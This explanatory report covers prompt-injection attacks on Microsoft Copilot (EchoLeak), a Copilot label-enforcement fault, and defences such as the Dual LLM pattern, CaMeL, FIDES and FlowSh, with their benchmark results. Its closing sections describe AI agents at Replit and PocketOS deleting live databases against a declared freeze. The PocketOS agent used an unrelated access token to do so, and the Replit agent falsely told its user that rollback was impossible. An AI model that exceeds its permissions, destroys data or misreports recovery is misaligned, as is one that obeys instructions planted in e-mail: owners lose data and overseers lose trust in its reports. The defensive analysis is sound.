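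The repair took about five months, partly because Microsoft first had to find the right teams and explain the problem to them. Gruss called this very long for a flaw of this kind. Microsoft first attempted a fix in April, but in May it discovered further weaknesses around the same flaw. It then completed the fix on its own servers before Aim published the research on 11 June 2025. Microsoft stated that customers did not have to do anything and that Aim had reported the issue "before our customers were impacted". According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft also said there was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. Customers could hardly have checked this themselves, because a victim would have seen so little.

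Customers also could not have installed a patch sooner, because Copilot runs only on Microsoft's servers. A company that buys a hosted assistant therefore needs its own switch, such as one that cuts the assistant off from outside mail while the supplier fixes the flaw. In June 2026, *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) reported another such flaw, which exposed company files and login codes.

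### The label that stopped working

Permissions alone are too coarse for some material. The head of claims is allowed to read a draft settlement, but the insurer might not want Copilot to work with it. Microsoft's office software handles this with sensitivity labels, which are tags such as "Confidential" that people or automatic rules attach to a document or an e-mail.

The tag alone does not necessarily keep Copilot out. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that a document can be labelled "Highly Confidential" while no rule enforces the label in Copilot. An administrator has to create that rule in Microsoft's data loss prevention (DLP) system. The option was still new for e-mail when it failed, having rolled out between June and September 2025 (Microsoft, 2025).

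Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test in which the rule worked. The tester sent a confidential message about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

In early 2026, Copilot summarised such messages anyway if they were in the Sent Items or Drafts folder. Microsoft's notice to customers, CW1226324, blamed a "code issue". The Stack reconstructed the sequence from Microsoft's alerts:

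- **21 January:** the earliest date Microsoft gives for the problem. It is unclear whether the fault began then or customers first reported it then.
- **3 February:** Microsoft logs the fault and begins to deploy a patch within three hours. The notice mentions Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages" and attracts little attention.
- **Mid-February:** the press picks up the story, about two weeks after the notice.
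- **18 and 19 February:** Microsoft contacts some of the affected customers and is still waiting for the fix to reach the remaining systems.

The fault thus lasted at least 13 days before Microsoft logged it, and about four weeks in some places. TechInformed pointed out that the notices did not include the number of companies or e-mails affected.

Microsoft later told the press, including ITPro, that the fault concerned e-mails users had written themselves and stored in those two folders in the desktop version of Outlook. It said that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see, and that a configuration update had gone out worldwide. This makes the fault much less serious than a leak to strangers, but not harmless. Sent replies often quote the message they answer, so they can contain other people's confidential words as well as the user's own. An employee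 might also paste Copilot's summary into an e-mail to someone who should not see the original.

Microsoft added that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact". The claim about access controls is consistent with what customers reported. The claim about data protection policies is true only of the settings, at most, because the rule was still switched on but had no effect in two folders.

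### What failing open means for a label

A label rule restricts what permissions allow. If the rule does not run, the protection fails open, because only the permission check remains and it approves every item the user may open. The result is the same whether the label service has crashed or, as may have happened here, part of the program never calls it. Copilot gives a normal-looking answer, and nobody receives an error message.

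A designer could reverse the default, so that the last program before the model accepts an e-mail only if it arrives with a recent result from the label check permitting its use. The fault of January 2026 would then probably have left Copilot unable to find anything in people's sent mail. Thousands of users would have complained within hours, and Saltzer and Schroeder saw such quick detection as the advantage of refusing by default. The drawback is that every brief failure of the label service would hide some data from the assistant, and a supplier who wants people to like the product has a reason to avoid that.

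In most of Copilot's documented gaps, it uses material that no rule has examined. Microsoft explains that the label rule does not cover e-mails from before 2025, calendar invitations, or files outside its two cloud storage services. DLP does not examine files that users upload with a question, either. A document that nobody has labelled also goes unexamined if the company's rule names only the labels it blocks. Even where the rule applies, a protected item can still appear among the sources of an answer, so users can see a revealing title.

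The insurer can test for such gaps before launch without special tools. It could put a labelled message with an invented project name in every mail folder, a calendar invitation and each document store, then ask Copilot about each name. According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, Sent Items looks like an easy place to test. The insurer should repeat the questions after launch, perhaps every night, because Microsoft can change Copilot at any time without asking. It should also wait before trusting a new rule. Microsoft's documentation allows up to four hours for a change to take effect, but Redmond (2026), in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, found that some new rules took far longer.

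### Repairs and what they cost

An attack like EchoLeak requires hostile text, private data in the same context and a way to send that data out. A designer can stop the attack by blocking any one of these, though some blocks have much smaller drawbacks than others.

**Stopping answers from loading outside content** is the least disruptive repair. Users lose some pictures and link previews, and occasionally have to open a website themselves. Reddy and Gujral judge that a strict rule on image sources would stop the automatic leak, as would a relay that fetches only addresses with a valid signature. They based this on analysis and did not run the attack. They also report that Microsoft now strips embedded images and certain links from incoming outside content. The repair does not protect against false information in an answer or a link that a user chooses to click.

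Web searches can also leak data, because the search terms leave the company. Administrators can now block web searches when a question contains data such as a card or passport number. The rule checks only what the user types, so it would not block a search containing a number that the model took from a retrieved file.

**An assistant can keep internal and outside material in separate contexts.** Reddy and Gujral suggest that it should answer from internal sources by default and use outside mail only when the user asks for it. This design would have stopped EchoLeak. A weaker version marks outside text with tags and tells the model not to obey it. This still relies on the model, and Ye and colleagues found that a text's style can override such tags. Researchers have also built systems that formally track the origin of each piece of data, which makes the model's judgement matter less.

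Microsoft has adopted part of this idea. Since June 2026, administrators have been able to try a rule that excludes all e-mail from outside senders from Copilot's answers. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) tested it with a message from Google about payments. The message stayed in the inbox, but Copilot could no longer find it. The test also exposed several costs:

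- Copilot loses everything that customers, suppliers and partners write, which in many jobs is the most useful part of the mailbox.
- The rule also applies to old mail, so the same question can suddenly produce a different answer.
- Copilot treats a sister company as an outsider if it has its own Microsoft 365 account, even when the two companies have formally linked their accounts.

The rule identifies outside mail by the sender's domain, so a supplier's e-mail forwarded by a colleague would presumably count as internal, even if it contained hidden instructions. The article suggests applying the rule only to likely targets such as executives, but according to Microsoft's general documentation, Copilot rules do not support the grouping feature this would require.

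The rule is off by default. Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026), a notice last updated in November, postponed general release from early 2027 to June 2027, two years after EchoLeak was disclosed. At the insurer, the rule would suit the finance director but be useless in the claims department, where nearly all the work arrives from outside. Claims handlers would need two assistants, one that reads a claimant's mail together with that claimant's record and another that searches internal documents. A person would have to transfer information between them.

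**Systems should check labels at retrieval and again at output.** The January fault got through because only one check kept labelled data from the model. The security firm Cyberoo recommends repeating the decision at a second point outside the index. A program could look up the labels of all the sources just before the answer appears and withhold the answer if any source is off limits. This slows answers, and it helps only if the two checks don't share code, since the same error would otherwise disable both.

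Microsoft's own check at output instead labels the new file. Since July 2026, a file that Copilot creates inherits the highest sensitivity label among the material it used. In *Copilot Created the Document*, Kusenberg (2026) describes asking for a report on an invented company takeover and receiving a document already marked "Highly Confidential". The label is based on the sources, without reassessing how sensitive the content is. A harmless summary can therefore end up with a label that keeps colleagues from reading it, and people may start to remove labels by hand. Inheritance also does not prevent Copilot from reading the sources.

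Microsoft has also tightened controls on input. In October 2026, Windows Forum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026) reported that one label setting now shuts off every feature in Word, Excel and PowerPoint that analyses a file's content. The change applies automatically to existing labels, so some users will have lost features without anyone at their company deciding to remove them. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reported that Microsoft plans a further control for unlabelled sensitive items in January 2027, initially for its Cowork agent. Microsoft has also announced that Copilot tells users when a rule has kept material out of an answer, which makes wrong refusals easier to notice and report.

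**A narrower index for each task** limits how much data an attack can reach, even if every other barrier fails. Microsoft offers a coarse version called Restricted Content Discovery, which lets administrators hide whole document sites from Copilot. Users can also turn off Copilot's access to their work data, but Microsoft leaves it on by default for people with a full licence. In one respect, Microsoft has reduced separation by replacing Copilot's separate work and web tabs with a single switch. When the switch is on, an answer can draw on company files, web pages and attachments together.

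A narrow index reduces usefulness the most, since people buy an office assistant largely to find things when they don't know where to look. The insurer could give claims handlers an assistant that searches only policy terms and open claims, and reserve the general one for staff whose work crosses departments. Somebody then has to keep the claims index up to date. If it lacks documents the handlers need, they will go back to the general assistant or upload the files themselves, and DLP does not examine uploads.

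## Separating trusted instructions from untrusted data: CaMeL and FIDES

A claims department has to read mail from outsiders, so it cannot prevent attacks like EchoLeak by keeping that mail away from its assistant. Two research designs, CaMeL from Google DeepMind and FIDES from Microsoft, let a model read untrusted text while ordinary software limits what the text can affect. Both build on an idea from 2023.

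### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two language models. The planner, which he calls the privileged model, takes instructions from the user and can use tools. The reader, or quarantined model, handles untrusted text and has no tools. A piece of ordinary software called the controller passes material between them. If a claims handler asks for a summary of the latest e-mail, the work goes like this:

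1. The controller gives the handler's request to the planner.
2. The planner asks for the latest e-mail. The controller fetches it and stores it in a variable, $VAR1, without showing the planner the text.
3. The planner asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the e-mail to the reader, which writes one.
4. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and tells the planner only that it is ready.
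5. The planner asks the controller to display $VAR2 to the handler.

An instruction hidden in the e-mail can spoil the summary, but the reader has no tools to carry it out, and the planner never receives it. Willison allowed one exception, in which the planner may receive an answer, such as "storm" or "burst pipe", that the controller can check against a fixed list. He nevertheless called his solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the planner undoes the protection.

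The pattern also has a gap that Willison had missed, because it protects the choice of actions but not their details. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits the discovery to Debenedetti and colleagues, who introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner correctly decides to read the notes, extract the address, fetch the document and send it. But the reader extracts the address, and a sentence planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The plan then runs unchanged and sends the document to the attacker. At the insurer, the same trick could change the account number for a payment.

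### CaMeL turns the request into a program

CaMeL keeps the two models but has the planner write a complete program before anyone opens the untrusted material. If a handler asks the insurer's assistant to pay claim 4711, the program might look like this:

```
mail = read_email(claim=4711)
account = ask_reader("Find the bank account number", mail)
propose_payment(claim=4711, account=account)
```

1. The planner writes the program from the handler's request and the descriptions of the tools, using a restricted form of the programming language Python.
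2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. If the program contains a choice, such as asking for an invoice when none is attached, the e-mail can affect which branch runs. It cannot add a new branch.
3. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. The account number comes from the e-mail, so it inherits the e-mail's tags.
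4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy for that tool. If the insurer accepts only account numbers from its own database, the payment stops here, and CaMeL can ask the handler what to do.

The check does not have to recognise fraud, because an account number from an e-mail carries the same tags whether the customer or a criminal wrote it. An attacker therefore gains nothing from better wording. But CaMeL also blocks genuine requests from customers who have changed banks.

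The design also helps protect privacy. The planner never receives the e-mail, so neither does the company that hosts the planner's model. Reading the e-mail is easier than planning, so a smaller model can do it, possibly on the insurer's own machines.

### FIDES: labels, joins and two rules

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies an older technique from computer security to the problem. Information-flow control labels data and restricts where data with a given label may go. The paper's system, FIDES, gives every piece of data one label for confidentiality and another for integrity.

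In the simplest version, confidentiality has two levels, public ⊑ secret, where ⊑ means that data may flow from the level on the left to the level on the right. A public price list may go into a secret file, but a secret file may not go onto a public website. For integrity, the order is trusted ⊑ untrusted, because trusted data may go anywhere, while untrusted data has to stay out of places that require trust.

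When the system combines two pieces of data, it labels the result with the join (⊔) of their labels, which is the lowest level at or above both. For example, public ⊔ secret = secret, and trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted. FIDES can't determine which parts of a model's context influenced its answer, so it labels the answer with the join of the labels on everything in that context.

A more precise version replaces "public" and "secret" with the set of people who may read something. The join is then the intersection of the sets. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both.

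FIDES checks these labels before a tool call, using two basic policies:

- **Trusted action.** A call with consequences may go ahead only if untrusted data did not influence it. In the strictest form, where ℓ is the label of the call and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels of its arguments, the integrity part of ℓ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ must be "trusted". A company can relax this for arguments that matter less, such as the text of a message.
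- **Permitted flow.** A call may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. If S is the set of permitted readers and R the set of recipients, then R ⊆ S must hold.

The first policy prevents an outsider's text from triggering an action. The second doesn't, but it limits what such an action could leak.

An ordinary agent would soon get stuck under these rules, because the first e-mail it read would make its whole context untrusted. FIDES therefore hides a tool's result in a variable if the result has a more restrictive label than the context. Unlike CaMeL, it plans one step at a time, and the planner may open a variable when it needs to see the content. The context then takes on the variable's label, which restricts all later calls.

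The planner can often avoid this by restricting the reader's answer to a fixed type. To decide whether to create a calendar entry, it needs only a yes or no on whether an e-mail contains a meeting request. A single yes or no cannot contain an instruction, so a policy can accept an untrusted one in places where it would refuse untrusted text. FIDES lets policies make this distinction by adding each answer's type to its label.

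### The insurer's e-mail, label by label

Suppose a fraudster e-mails the insurer in Maria Keller's name, claiming €120 for spoiled food. The e-mail gives a new bank account and contains a hidden instruction to send her customer record to an outside address. A handler asks the assistant to confirm the claim to the customer and propose a payment. The insurer requires outgoing mail to satisfy both policies, but allows a message to contain untrusted text if the recipient is trusted.

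| Step | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The handler makes the request | Trusted; anyone may read | The planner sees it |
| A tool fetches Keller's record | Trusted; staff and Keller | FIDES hides it in a variable |
| A tool fetches the e-mail | Untrusted; staff and Keller | FIDES hides it in a variable |
| The reader summarises the e-mail | Untrusted; staff and Keller | The summary inherits the e-mail's labels |
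| The planner sends the summary and policy details to the address on record | Call and recipient trusted; text untrusted; staff and Keller | **Permitted**, because Keller may read the text |
| The planner proposes a payment to the account in the e-mail | Call trusted; account untrusted | **Refused** by the trusted-action policy |
| The planner opens the e-mail, obeys it and sends the record to the outside address | Call and recipient untrusted; record for staff and Keller only | **Refused** by both policies |

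The last attempt could happen only if the planner opened the e-mail. FIDES would then also refuse the legitimate confirmation, because the planner would be proposing it in an untrusted context. The assistant would have to start again or ask the handler.

The payment amount is harder to handle than the account number, because the insurer has the account number on file but can learn the value of the spoiled food only from the claimant. If the policy required every argument to be trusted, the assistant could never propose a payment. The insurer could accept an untrusted number up to a limit, say €500, because a number can hardly carry instructions. A customer could still overstate a claim, but insurers faced that risk before they used AI.

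The permitted-flow policy also catches an ordinary mistake. If the assistant fetches the record of the other Maria Keller and puts her policy details into the confirmation, the readers of the combined text are {staff, first Keller} ∩ {staff, second Keller}, which leaves only the staff, so FIDES would refuse to send it to either customer. Costa and colleagues also describe a looser setting that applies only the trusted-action policy, on the assumption that a trusted request to disclose something is intentional. That would let this mistake through, so the insurer should keep both policies.

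### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the benchmark most of this research uses, contains 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel booking, banking and the workplace chat program Slack. Testers run the tasks normally and then again with an attacker's instructions planted in the data. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES mainly with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

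| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no defence | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

In the attack runs, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and none against FIDES. With FIDES's policy checks switched off, 21 attacks succeeded, because hiding the text in variables did not stop the planner from opening a variable and continuing as usual.

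Averaged over the four settings, task completion fell from 84% to 50%. About 24 points of this loss came from hiding data in variables, since GPT-4o confused their names or opened them unnecessarily, and about 11 came from the policy checks. A better model helps with handling variables. With o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. But many banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, which the policy is designed to block.

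The CaMeL paper states that the design "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". Later reruns confirm its security but show it to be much less useful than that suggests. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, ran it with four newer models on the 21 Slack tasks. It completed 13 to 17 tasks with its policies off and only 4 to 6 with them on. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, also found that switching on the policies halved the number of banking tasks it completed. All three groups were presenting systems of their own, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL to a different set-up, which may have lowered its score. In the other two studies, however, the drop comes from the policies alone, since the rest of CaMeL stayed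 the same.

The perfect security scores also need to be interpreted with care. Zhou and colleagues found that all four of their models resisted all 105 Slack attacks even without policies, so AgentDojo's standard attacks are now a weak test of the design around a recent model. They therefore tested the worst case on their own system, ELBA, which makes the model write its actions in a programming language that rejects many forbidden operations before they run. Whenever a sub-agent read the planted text, the researchers replaced its task with the attacker's instructions. Depending on the model, up to 42% of these attacks succeeded without policies, but none of the 735 attempts on each model succeeded with them.

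ELBA also completed 8 to 10 of the Slack tasks with policies on, about twice as many as CaMeL. Its policy lowers a model's privileges to those of the source it has just read, which is the rule David C recommends. However, ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL. CaMeL writes one program at the start, while ELBA calls the model again as new data comes in.

### Fewer requests for approval

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that these comparisons are unfair to the secure designs. In practice, many ordinary agents ask a person before they do anything consequential, but benchmarks score them as if somebody had approved every request. With the model o3-mini, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks without any approval, and FIDES completed 50.1%.

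Their own agent, Prudentia, reached 59.1%. It runs on top of FIDES but tells the planner about the labels and policies, so that the planner can look for a route that needs no approval. It also has to justify opening a variable first. With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19 approvals across the benchmark, compared with 37 for FIDES, and completed 73.2% of tasks, compared with 75.7%.

Some of the saving comes from endorsement, in which a person declares untrusted data trustworthy. If an e-mail contains a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the e-mail once instead of approving ten actions. The experiments assume that the person judges correctly. At the insurer, a handler who endorsed a whole e-mail would also endorse any white text hidden in it, and the assistant could then act on that text without asking her again. It would be safer to show her a single extracted value, such as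 "€120", and ask her to endorse only that.

Approval fatigue is a particular problem with shell commands, whose effects are hard to predict. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends label tracking to the shell. FlowSh runs each command in a sandbox and records which files it opens and which servers it contacts. The command's output and every file it writes take the join of the labels on those files and servers. Changes to files go into a temporary layer first. If a change violates a policy, the user can accept or discard all of the command's changes together. FlowSh has to check network requests before they are sent, because they can't be undone.

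The researchers compared FlowSh with a permissive sandbox, using the recent model GPT-6.2 Sol. Each system had to request approval for any action it could not guarantee was safe, so the permissive sandbox requested approval very often.

| | Permissive sandbox | FlowSh |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals per completed office task | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Office tasks completed | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Approvals per completed programming task | 9.7 | 0.4 |
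| Programming tasks completed | 77.5% | 67.8% |

FlowSh took 17–34% longer and used 17–55% more tokens. In a separate test without approvals, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote once the planted text reached it. All 51 attacks succeeded in the permissive sandbox, and none of 40 succeeded in FlowSh. FlowSh completed 58.8% of the ordinary office tasks in this mode.

FlowSh did worse than that average on the kind of task the insurer handles. It completed every office task whose data was entirely trusted or entirely public. But of the 27 runs that needed both untrusted and secret data, it completed only 6 without approval, and 21 with about 2.5 approvals each. Claims handling always needs both, because it combines a stranger's text with a customer's record. The insurer can expect fewer interruptions from such a system, but it will still need handlers to answer them.

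### Stored data and several agents

An agent also has to keep the labels on data it stores for later. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) describe an agent that saves an invoice on Monday, including an attacker's bank account. On Tuesday the user asks it to pay the invoice they discussed on Monday. If the agent has kept the account number but lost its label, it may pay the attacker because nothing marks the number as untrusted.

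SPA stores each result with its labels and shows later planners only a description of it. The planner writes one complete plan per request, and a checker examines every data flow in the plan before anything runs. In a version of AgentDojo that spreads each task over several requests, 0.2% of attacks succeeded. This figure includes two runs that the benchmark counted as successful attacks although SPA had rejected the plan.

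The label checks again greatly reduced task completion, from 53.0% to 29.0% on ordinary AgentDojo and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the version with several requests. Without the checks, only 0.4% and 0.3% of attacks had succeeded, so on these tests the labels added little security while making the system much less useful. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the standard attacks are a weak test of delayed ones. An attack like Tuesday's payment needs only a false account number, not a hidden instruction, and a fixed plan would carry it out if nothing checked the labels.

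Similar problems arise when one agent passes work to another, as in Allianz's system. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) protected three agents individually with CaMeL and asked the first to send a colleague a summary of job applications. A second agent fetched the applications from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to e-mail the data to an outsider. The first agent correctly treated the text as untrusted. But it then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated everything in a request as a trusted instruction and e-mailed the data to the outsider.

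Their remedy is a protocol that gives agents two separate channels, one for instructions and one for untrusted data with its labels. In the wider benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent individually, and none with the new protocol. Attacks therefore rarely succeeded through the gap between agents in these tests, but an attacker who knows how a company's agents are connected can target it. An insurer that buys its claims agents from several suppliers should ask whether the labels stay attached when data passes from one agent to another.

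### What strict labels cost

The most obvious objection is that these defences make the AI less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their protocol reduces usefulness less as models improve, but they ran it without any additional policies. The reruns of CaMeL by Zhou and colleagues suggest that better models recover less of the usefulness lost to the policies themselves. A model can learn to handle variables, but it cannot complete a task that requires obeying an outsider's text if the policy forbids this. Kolluri and colleagues' reply is convincing where a company would require approval anyway, as the insurer does for larger payments. It is weaker for a general office assistant, whose users often want it to act on what other people write.

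Labels also tend to spread until everything is untrusted and secret. FlowSh, for example, counts a whole file as read if a command opens it, and applies one combined label to everything the command produces. Researchers can reduce the spread by labelling individual fields, restricting answers to fixed types, or regenerating a model's answer from only the messages that influenced it. Each refinement adds software that has to be correct. A simpler option is for the insurer to start a new context for every claim, so that restrictions from one claim never carry over to the next.

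Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this, and Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits he has trouble thinking through such policies himself. The amount of work depends on how much the agent can do. Costa and colleagues covered all of AgentDojo with three generic policies, and the insurer needs rules only for the few tools that send, pay or change something.

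Labelling the data correctly may be harder. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but no company has a list of the attacks it will face. If the insurer labels a shared folder as trusted and forgets that repair firms can upload to it, the checks will approve whatever the firms put there. Treating every source as untrusted until somebody has examined it would follow Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, but it would cause more refusals in the first weeks.

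The tracking software can have gaps. Garby and colleagues describe a program that sets a marker to "rich" and changes it only if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the program leaves the marker unchanged, so CaMeL still labels it public even though it now reveals the secret that the balance is high. An attacker would find this hard to exploit, because the planner writes the program before it sees any outside text. FIDES deliberately leaves a related gap. An observer may be able to infer a secret from which tools the agent calls, and Costa and colleagues accept this because a stricter rule would block almost every public action after the agent had read anything secret. Garby and colleagues built a system with a computer-checked proof that its tracking has no such gaps, apart from what an observer might learn from whether a program finishes. Even so, 2 of 1,296 attacks on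 it succeeded.

Finally, some harm involves no forbidden action. A hidden sentence can make the reader return an empty summary or leave out an important fact, and every label will still be correct. Costa and colleagues call these text-to-text attacks and don't count them as successful. Labels also don't ensure that decisions are sensible. In one AgentDojo task, FIDES was supposed to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged the transactions by their amounts alone, without opening the descriptions, and changed the password. The policy permitted this because no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

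At the insurer, a text-to-text attack could do damage through the one message the policies permit, the confirmation to the customer. This message contains a summary of an untrusted e-mail, and a sentence hidden in that e-mail could turn the summary into a promise to pay €5,000. The insurer could require trusted text for outgoing mail as well. The assistant would then have to fill in fixed templates with the claim number and date from the database, and a handler would write anything else with the original e-mail in front of her.

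## Keeping deletions reversible: the Replit database loss

Label checks protect a company against text from outsiders, but an agent can also destroy data while working on its own user's trusted instructions. This happened in July 2025 on Replit, a platform where people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. The agent deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes, then told its user that a rollback was impossible. The user tried one anyway and got his data back.

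### What SaaStr lost and recovered

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was using Replit to build an app for its members. Replit's agent ran some queries that returned nothing, then sent destructive commands to the production database, deleting 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,190 company profiles. According to SaaStr, this happened after nine days and more than 100 hours of work. SaaStr had assumed that the test version and the published app had separate databases, but both used the same one.

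Lemkin had declared what Fortune (2025) calls a "code and action freeze" and, according to SaaStr, warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The freeze existed only in the conversation, and Replit had no setting to enforce it.

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, he reported that the rollback had in fact worked. SaaStr calls the agent's answer a lie, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which is a simpler explanation. A model can write a confident answer even when it lacks information, so the agent's statement that it had "panicked" is also poor evidence of why it deleted anything.

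The Stack had little sympathy for Lemkin, noting that Replit's quick-start guide already described the rollback, that he had not published his exact prompts, and that calling a trial project "production" overstated its importance. The stakes were probably low in this case, but Replit apps in general used a single database at the time, including any that served paying customers.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, as NDTV reported. Within days, Replit began separating test databases from live ones. It also improved its rollback function, gave the agent access to the documentation, and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a freeze.

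According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads live data through a read-only replica. When a user publishes a new version, Replit flags changes to the database's structure that could remove data, and applies them only after the user approves. The protection covers the database that Replit manages, but if a user has stored another live database's password in the project, the agent may still be able to change that database.

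### PocketOS and the backups in the same place

A more serious case followed on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how the programming agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a login problem in a test environment. The agent tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also be used to delete volumes. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

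PocketOS's regular backups were in the same volume and were deleted with it. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day reconstructing the bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails.

On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Railway's chief executive saying this took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. Railway keeps a further set of backups off-site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's control panel.

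Both companies got their data back because there was one copy the agent could not reach. At Replit, the agent's commands changed the contents of the database but evidently not the platform's stored checkpoints. At PocketOS, the copy belonged to the supplier, and PocketOS did not know about it for two days.

A company should not count on such a copy unless its contract guarantees access. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, the Railway customer denseflux reported in July 2026 that Railway's own agent had wiped a live database that had no backups switched on. Railway's support bot replied that the company could not restore data after user actions, including actions its agent takes on users' behalf.

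### Why an instruction is not a safeguard

A warning in the model's context can make a forbidden tool call less likely, but it doesn't change how the database handles the call if the model makes it anyway. Crane, whose project rules also told the agent not to run destructive commands, calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing".

A permission works inside the database. In PostgreSQL, the database software Replit uses, a new account cannot read or change an existing table until an administrator allows it. The insurer could give its agent this permission:

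```
GRANT SELECT ON claims TO claims_agent;
```

The account can now read the claims table but not change it. If the agent tries to delete a claim, the database returns an error and the claim stays.

Users' instructions also rarely list which actions are off limits, so an agent has to infer the boundaries from context, according to *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026). *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) lists irreversible actions that agents from suppliers including Replit, Google, Anthropic and Cursor took on production systems.

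A filter that looks for dangerous commands has a similar weakness, because a command can destroy data without containing a word like "delete". Antipov (2026) retells a developer's Reddit post about a personal website in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Russian for "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). Claude Opus 5 was using a tool that compares two versions of a database's structure. The tool starts by emptying a scratch database, but Claude gave it the address of the live one, and all 22 tables lost their contents. The developer recovered most of the data from backups and other sources but had to rebuild the site. The tool could not have emptied anything if it had been using a read-only account.

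Withholding a permission protects data only if the agent cannot find a stronger credential nearby, and the agent at PocketOS found one. Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. A company should therefore test what each credential can do before an agent can access it, and not rely on the credential's intended purpose.

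### Ways to make changes reversible

Replit's main fix was to separate test and live data. Each database also needs its own credentials, and the agent must not be able to access those for the live one. This protects live data from mistakes during building and testing, but not from a faulty change that a person approves for the live system. For example, Replit warns that if a user renames a column and does not confirm the rename when publishing, the data in it disappears. Users can first try such changes on a temporary copy of the live system. Separation also gives little protection against errors by the insurer's claims component, because its job is to change live records.

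A component of that kind can propose changes first and commit them later. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built a system that does this for whole tasks:

1. Changes to files and other local data go into a shadow copy. Messages and other outgoing actions wait in an outbox.
2. Before anything takes effect, software checks the combined result against the user's request, the agent's authority and the company's policy. It also considers which earlier results each action is based on.
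3. If the result passes, the system applies the changes and releases the outbox. Otherwise it discards the changes and blocks the messages.

Cordon checks the whole task because each step can look harmless on its own. An agent might read a log that contains a password, summarise the log, and send the summary to a staff chat. In 45 risky tasks, an ordinary agent carried out the forbidden action every time. Existing types of defence stopped 14 of these actions, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the tasks around this kind of risk, so the figures do not show how often it occurs in ordinary work. This kind of check cannot catch a wrong change that breaks no rule, such as closing a claim that should stay open.

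Database transactions complete fully or not at all. To close a claim, the insurer's software might have to change the claim's status, release the money set aside for it and remove it from a handler's task list, all in one transaction. If the software crashes after the second change, the database undoes both. This prevents half-finished work, but a wrong command can still complete. A database can delete 1,206 records in one transaction, and the same mechanism cannot undo the deletion once the transaction is complete.

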